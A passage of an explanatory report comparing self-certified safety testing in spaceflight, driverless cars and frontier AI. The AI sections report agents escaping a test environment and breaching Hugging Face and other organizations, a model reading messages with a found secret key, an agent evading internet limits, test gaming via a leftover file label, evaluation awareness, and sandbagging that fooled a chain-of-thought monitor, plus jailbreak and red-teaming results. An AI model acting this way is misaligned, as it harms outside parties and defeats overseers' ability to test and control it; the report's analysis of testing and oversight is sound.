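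No such limit applies to the people on board. The operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, describe the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that there may be unknown hazards. Passengers then sign a consent form. The Space Shuttle, a government vehicle, lost two crews in 135 flights. A passenger on an equally reliable private spacecraft would face about 15,000 times the risk that the FAA allows for any one person on the ground.

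Congress set up this regime in 2004 and barred the FAA from writing most rules for the safety of those on board. The bar was to last eight years, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently in the annual defence bill of December 2024, as SpaceNews reported. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says the FAA may begin to regulate on 1 January 2028. Until then the agency can restrict a design or practice only after it has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or come close to doing so.

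Companies argue that spacecraft are still too few and too varied for common standards. One firm launches a capsule on a rocket while another drops a rocket plane from a carrier aircraft, and a rule written for one could be useless or harmful for the other. The companies also point out that passengers choose to go. The safety record partly supports their case, since by May 2025 no commercial human spaceflight had killed a passenger or a member of the public.

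Opponents reply that the FAA should not have to wait for a serious injury or a near miss before acting on a danger it can already see. Passengers also can't learn much from the safety record while flights are rare. Under the statistical rule used for drug trials, a spacecraft that has flown 20 times without a fatal accident could still have one on about one flight in seven.

The public's safety is hard to separate from that of the people on board, because an error that breaks up a spacecraft can also drop debris on people below. In the one fatal accident, in October 2014, the co-pilot of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo unlocked its movable tail too early on a test flight. The craft broke up over the Mojave Desert, killing him and injuring the pilot. The NTSB blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to protect against a single human error. The FAA had waived its requirement for a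 fuller analysis of such errors, on the grounds that other precautions protected the public. NTSB investigators also found that FAA managers had dropped some of their staff's technical questions because they did not seem to concern public safety.

Consent is a good argument for letting test pilots and wealthy adventurers fly. It is weaker for a researcher whose employer buys the seat, and even weaker when the operator does not know the risk. If the bar expired, the FAA would still have to propose each rule and hear objections to it, so nothing would be banned automatically.

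Launch companies also have limited liability for harm to outsiders. They must show, usually with insurance, that they can pay for damage up to the largest loss the FAA considers probable. The government would pay claims above that amount, up to a much higher ceiling, similar to how it once covered reactors under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress extended this arrangement through September 2028.

### Cars without drivers

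In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which made carmakers responsible for certifying that their own cars met federal standards. In Europe a government authority must approve each type of car before the maker can sell it, and a technical service carries out or witnesses the tests. The two systems have similar requirements for brakes, lamps and seat belts, and both were long designed for cars with human drivers. When companies began to replace the driver with software, American carmakers could certify that a car met every federal standard even though none covered how the software drove. Each state decided whether to allow such cars on its roads.

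Arizona welcomed driverless cars without asking companies to submit test results first. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's human operator was watching a television programme on her phone.

NTSB investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing in front of the car. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When it finally detected an emergency, a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms held back braking for one second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would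 not interfere with each other.

Uber's engineers could have found these faults by wheeling a dummy and a bicycle across a closed track. The company relied instead on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, and a few months before the crash it had cut back from two operators per car to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family.

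California required permits for driverless cars, so the state could remove a company from the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

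The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and paid fines of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines did, just as a limit on production hurt Boeing more than the FAA's penalties.

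### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The United States has about 1.2 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or one per 83 million. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 × 83 million, or about 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 200 cars, each averaging 20 miles per hour for 20 hours a day, would take more than eight years to cover that distance.

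| What the developer wants to show | Deaths in the driverless fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers | 0 | 250 million |
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers | 1 | 395 million |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | About 48 | 5 billion |

In the last row, human drivers would have about 60 deaths over the same distance, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. Developers also change the software often, which means much of the mileage comes from versions they no longer use. A fleet in a warm city with slow traffic may look safer than the national average only because it avoids snow and rural highways.

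Developers therefore also count less serious crashes, which happen often enough to allow a comparison sooner. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025 and reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. The comparison is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check part of it because NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021. It is good evidence that the cars reduce injuries, but weaker evidence that they reduce deaths, which may have different causes.

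Crash rates also miss faults that affect a whole fleet at once. When a blackout in San Francisco put out traffic signals, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road, a member of Congress said at a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive. Hundreds of taxis running the same software can make the same mistake at once, whereas a human driver's mistake rarely spreads to other cars.

### The rules in 2026

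No US federal law specifically covers the safety of driverless vehicles. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the proposed SELF DRIVE Act as the first that would. The bill would set safety standards, override state laws on driverless cars and let companies build cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February, Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

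The bill relies on safety cases, which are developers' written arguments, with evidence, that their systems are acceptably safe. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to the regulator. His objection is serious, because a safety case that only the developer reads adds little to the developer's own testing. If the bill also overrode state laws, it could weaken the permit powers that California used against Cruise.

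Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced more easily. In May a House committee approved a national framework for them by 62 votes to 2 as part of a larger transport bill (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). In mid-June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the framework as a proposal.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorization before anyone may use it as self-driving. It must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The government plans to issue permits for pilot passenger services from 2026 and to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first covered only small production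 runs.

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It passed two texts because countries disagree about who should certify a car. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles by type. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can also adopt.

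GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the second text's requirements for manufacturers. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. The track tests could include a pedestrian with a bicycle, and monitoring could reveal faults too rare to appear in any test. Officials judge this evidence under type approval, while the manufacturer would judge it under self-certification.

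Neither version solves the problem shown by the mileage figures. An official who reads a safety case has no more miles of driving to go on than the company that wrote it, and must decide whether the company's simulations resemble real streets. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the texts but called them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

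## Frontier AI: developers testing their own models

Frontier AI companies, like the developers of driverless cars, choose most of their own tests, judge the results and decide when to release their products. A frontier model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and then by trial and error on practice tasks, a stage called reinforcement learning. Because its developers do not program its abilities directly, they cannot work out from a design what it can do. They test it partly to find out, whereas engineers test a boiler to check that it can do a known job safely.

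### From GPT-2 to the company frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the next nine months while watching for misuse, and published the full model that November. In a staged release, the public still tests the product, but starts with a weaker version.

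Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. It published the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Stix and colleagues list this promise among several voluntary schemes. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Each company defined levels of dangerous ability in advance and said what safeguards it would need before going further with a model that reached one of those levels.

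### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at Critical for cyberattacks, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

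Developers first test what a model can do. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore ran some tests on a version without the usual refusals. For others, it also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct. The table lists the four biology tests for the High level.

| What the questions covered | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
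|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI based the warning levels on human experts' scores. Astra exceeded three of the four levels, but it exceeded the one in the third row only if refusals count as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High.

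A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it could enable an expert to create a new kind of threat. OpenAI used four tests that asked Astra to make predictions, such as how a change to a protein would alter its function, and Astra scored below the warning level on all of them. OpenAI had set that level for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Like early estimates of the risk of reactor accidents, these levels rest on judgement because there are no past accidents to calibrate them. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, some versions of the model had used a label left in the test's files to infer how many correct answers each question had.

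OpenAI's tests of Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks included a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser's software. Astra scored 100%, but its training data may have included some of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws that became public after that data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts at OpenAI then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could supervise but not suggest ideas. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the released version.

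A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met this description, although Irregular, a security company that also tested it, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's judgment was more severe than Irregular's results alone would have suggested, which is some evidence of candour, but rating a model as exceptionally good at hacking also advertises its abilities.

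The next step is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people and programs try to make the model misbehave. They often use jailbreaks, which are messages worded to get past the model's refusals. Without its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of one set of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had generated the requests to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, one part of which took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, or about 23 years on a single chip. It found new jailbreaks this way and added countermeasures. Four private firms also attacked the model and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

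OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions when nobody was trying to misuse it. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI coding tools, and used another model to review Astra's actions. That model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would include roughly 630 such cases. In one of the 34, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

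Finally, the company decides whether its safeguards match the danger. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had added filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring that can stop a task, and limits on who may use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders approved the release. They relied on a confidential report, which the system card summarizes.

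OpenAI approved Astra even though one safeguard had become weaker. Developers look for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before answering. Astra's notes contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and it could also solve harder problems without writing any. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour outweighed this loss. That may be right, but the people who made this judgement had a finished product to sell, and the public saw the full evidence only on release day. OpenAI has since corrected some health scores in the card and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

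### Who sets the thresholds

Frontier AI companies can rewrite their own standards, whereas a lamp maker that found Underwriters Laboratories' standard too strict could complain or try a rival laboratory but could not change the standard itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the revised policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

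Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the world could end up less safe. The argument has some force. A careful company that pauses loses customers and influence, and it delays the technology only until a rival catches up. American aircraft builders, who also had careless rivals, asked the government in the 1920s for rules that would bind all of them. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge in 2023. Its argument also shows that bystanders cannot rely on a voluntary threshold, because a company may drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

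OpenAI also plans to change its rules. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as part of a general tightening. Because OpenAI sets these rules itself, it can also loosen them.

### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products for the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

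METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

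On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations, some as early as April, during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

None of these organizations had agreed to the tests. Liability could work fairly well for breaches like these, because investigators traced the damage to companies that can probably pay for it. It would work less well for the disasters OpenAI itself plans for, which include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar break-in at financial institutions.

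OpenAI believes that its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is reassuring about the product, but a developer often has to remove the safeguards to measure a dangerous ability, so a model may be at its most dangerous during testing. Reactor engineers took their riskiest experiments to the Idaho desert, whereas software developers can only cut a test's connections to the outside world, and an agent skilled at finding flaws may find one that lets it reconnect.

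### Models that recognize tests

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A frontier model may behave differently in a test without anyone having programmed it to. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as strong evidence that Astra was safe.

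OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Astra for similar faults and got different results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55% of runs. AISI simulated a hard hacking task in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

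AISI could not tell whether Astra attacked because it had noticed that the targets were simulated. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would treat real targets. But according to AISI, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds in earlier incidents. A model that makes this mistake can damage real systems. OpenAI's own test was reasonable, and OpenAI warned that it covered only two planted targets. AISI, an outside tester with a different idea of what might go wrong, found the weakness that OpenAI's test had missed.

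A model could also hide a dangerous ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge and to conceal it. A monitor that read Astra's working notes caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it would sandbag on its own. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it probably could not reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. This makes a low score on a capability test much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

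### Harm before release

A test before release comes too late for anyone the model harms during development. It also doesn't cover use by the company's own staff, which Stix and colleagues call internal deployment. They warn that a model used inside the company may be more capable than any model on sale, have fewer safeguards, and help build its successors. A company might also keep its best model to itself to stay ahead of competitors, in which case a pre-release test would never apply to it.

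In 2025 Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and thought that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them, but no court had to accept that reading. American drug law once had a comparable gap that let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors without telling the FDA.

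Tests can also become outdated after release. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about a new product, a set of always-on agents that run on the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes in models, software and users' behaviour can make an assessment misleading within days or weeks.

### The pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI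 said on 18 August that many jobs involving Astra were still on hold until they met its new security requirements.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It adds that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing if a model became Critical. OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass behaviour tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them for coding. Stix and colleagues had recommended much the same the year before.

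The pause probably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so it was not merely symbolic. But OpenAI chose how long to pause, wrote the new requirements, and decided when it had met them. In September OpenAI halted work on its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on its internet access, despite the repairs made in August.

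### Could anyone else run the tests?

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI's red-teamers can read a model's full chain of thought and the confidential rules behind its safeguards, which makes weaknesses easier to find. To test self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research, which an outsider would not have had, and the model solved 32 of them. Few outside groups could pay for 200,000 hours of computing, and giving many people a version of the model that does not refuse requests would be dangerous.

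But these arguments are mostly about access, which a developer can grant. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. AISI could not complete some of its tests of how well monitors could catch Astra, and had little time for the rest. Longer and fuller access would have made both groups' results more informative. The attacks that AISI saw in its simulation suggest that outside testers have the necessary skill.

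*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including an employee of UL Solutions, a company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms, and argue that AI companies could do the same. They write that a developer that gives outsiders access to confidential information can currently strongly influence when those outsiders work, what they examine and what they publish. Supporters of embedded evaluators and of new state laws hope to reduce that influence.

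## Frontier AI: outside evaluators, audit laws and licensing bills

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders who tested a frontier model usually had a few days or weeks with it, and the developer had a say in what they published. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it use a version without guardrails and read the model's chain of thought. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. In September, Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked unpaid, set the model five tasks and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it. METR had no power to delay either release, and METR (2026) cautioned that it had not tried to verify whether Claude Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

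### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as the first step in a plan to slow the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company can look for problems that it did not think to mention, while those working remotely mostly see how the model responds.

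Six days later more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who assess risks, including private conversations with employees and direct contact with the board. Under the proposed conditions, companies could remove trade secrets and private or dangerous information from a report, but only for a limited time. Evaluators could not have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depended on their findings. They would need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reported something unflattering. Several signatories run evaluation groups, which would gain work from the conditions but lose other income, because they could not sell a company much else while evaluating it.

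OpenAI published its own list on 22 September, with four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow software makers such a delay because criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct, which nobody else can exploit.

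### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work inside the company. The six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic may share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague.

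Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

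Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to removals that they can challenge. METR, in the top tier, has similar rights to publish and much wider access.

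METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It therefore avoids the problem that Underwriters Laboratories faced once manufacturers were paying for its work. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, so it may pass Anthropic's test of independence, but it would probably fail the one in the open letter, which rules out other significant business.

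Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders cannot otherwise see the risks in time. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its opinion. Anthropic also chose METR and can decline to invite it back.

### What METR found

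On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team's work. They show what evaluators can learn with good access and how much of it they can share. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

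Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

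That is a good reason to withhold a training method, but the public still has to rely on METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A second evaluator with the same access could show how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgement, which is one reason the signatories of the open letter wanted companies to embed several organizations.

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. It disagreed with Anthropic on one point, finding it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for models that might automate AI research. A company is most likely to favour itself on borderline judgements like this one. METR could publish its disagreement, but it could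 not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

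METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's researchers.

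The two most detailed sets of terms, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, differ most on conversations with staff.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors | OpenAI provides tools and computing power |
| What may the evaluators see? | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
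| Whom may they talk to? | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI |
| What can they publish? | Their findings, less information in narrow categories | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for confidential details to be removed |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alarm, OpenAI would have little reason to confirm the story, and Apollo might not have access to the records that would prove it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and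 how this limited its conclusions.

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff matters, she said, because "They tell you what you're missing." Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, but few people know more about what outside investigators need.

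Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is the harshest critique. It points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams, gives each group different terms, and has agreed to a narrower study than METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the point about the narrower study comes from a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement.

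OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The reply is fair for a pilot, but it is a less convincing defence of the limits on conversation, because OpenAI could have let its staff talk freely without waiting for an industry standard.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but said that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer by helping to debug them, but an assessor that helped to fix a model would later be judging its own work.

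### Four levels of assurance

An outsider who has "assessed" a model may have spent a week asking questions or a year inside the company, and the word doesn't tell readers which. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine its risk management as well as its models. AAL-3 requires deeper and more sustained verification. AAL-4 is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Rival countries might need something like AAL-4 before they could rely on a treaty limiting AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier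 developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the higher levels need more research first.

METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 fit AAL-1 at best, while METR's team inside Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Apollo's work at OpenAI seems to fall between them, because Apollo has deep access to records on one subject but depends on OpenAI for its witnesses. None of these arrangements approaches AAL-4, since each company decides which systems the evaluators may enter and could leave one out.

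The levels measure the quality of the examination, not how dangerous the model is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a company's safeguards were poor, but someone else would still have to decide whether the company could release the model.

### The states move from disclosure to audits

California passed the first American law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. He objected that it selected models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

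SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The developer still does the testing and decides whether to release the model. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed, so the law first makes companies produce evidence and lets officials check it.

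New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent third party audit them every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the full text to state officials on request. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed the bill, which Mondaq describes as the first American requirement of its kind.

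Large developers have reasons to support such laws. They can already afford the audits, which cost them less than a delay would, and one set of rules across three big states is easier to follow than three different ones. The public gains a regular examination that a company cannot cancel when it becomes inconvenient, although the company still chooses, and presumably pays, the auditor. The summary may be too vague for outsiders to use, and the officials who can demand the full report will need staff who understand it.

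The states' definition of a reportable incident also has a gap. Illinois counts a loss of control that causes death or injury, the theft of a model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar attack might not count unless it met the test for deception, even though the break-in was one of the clearest warnings of 2026. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

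### California licenses the auditors

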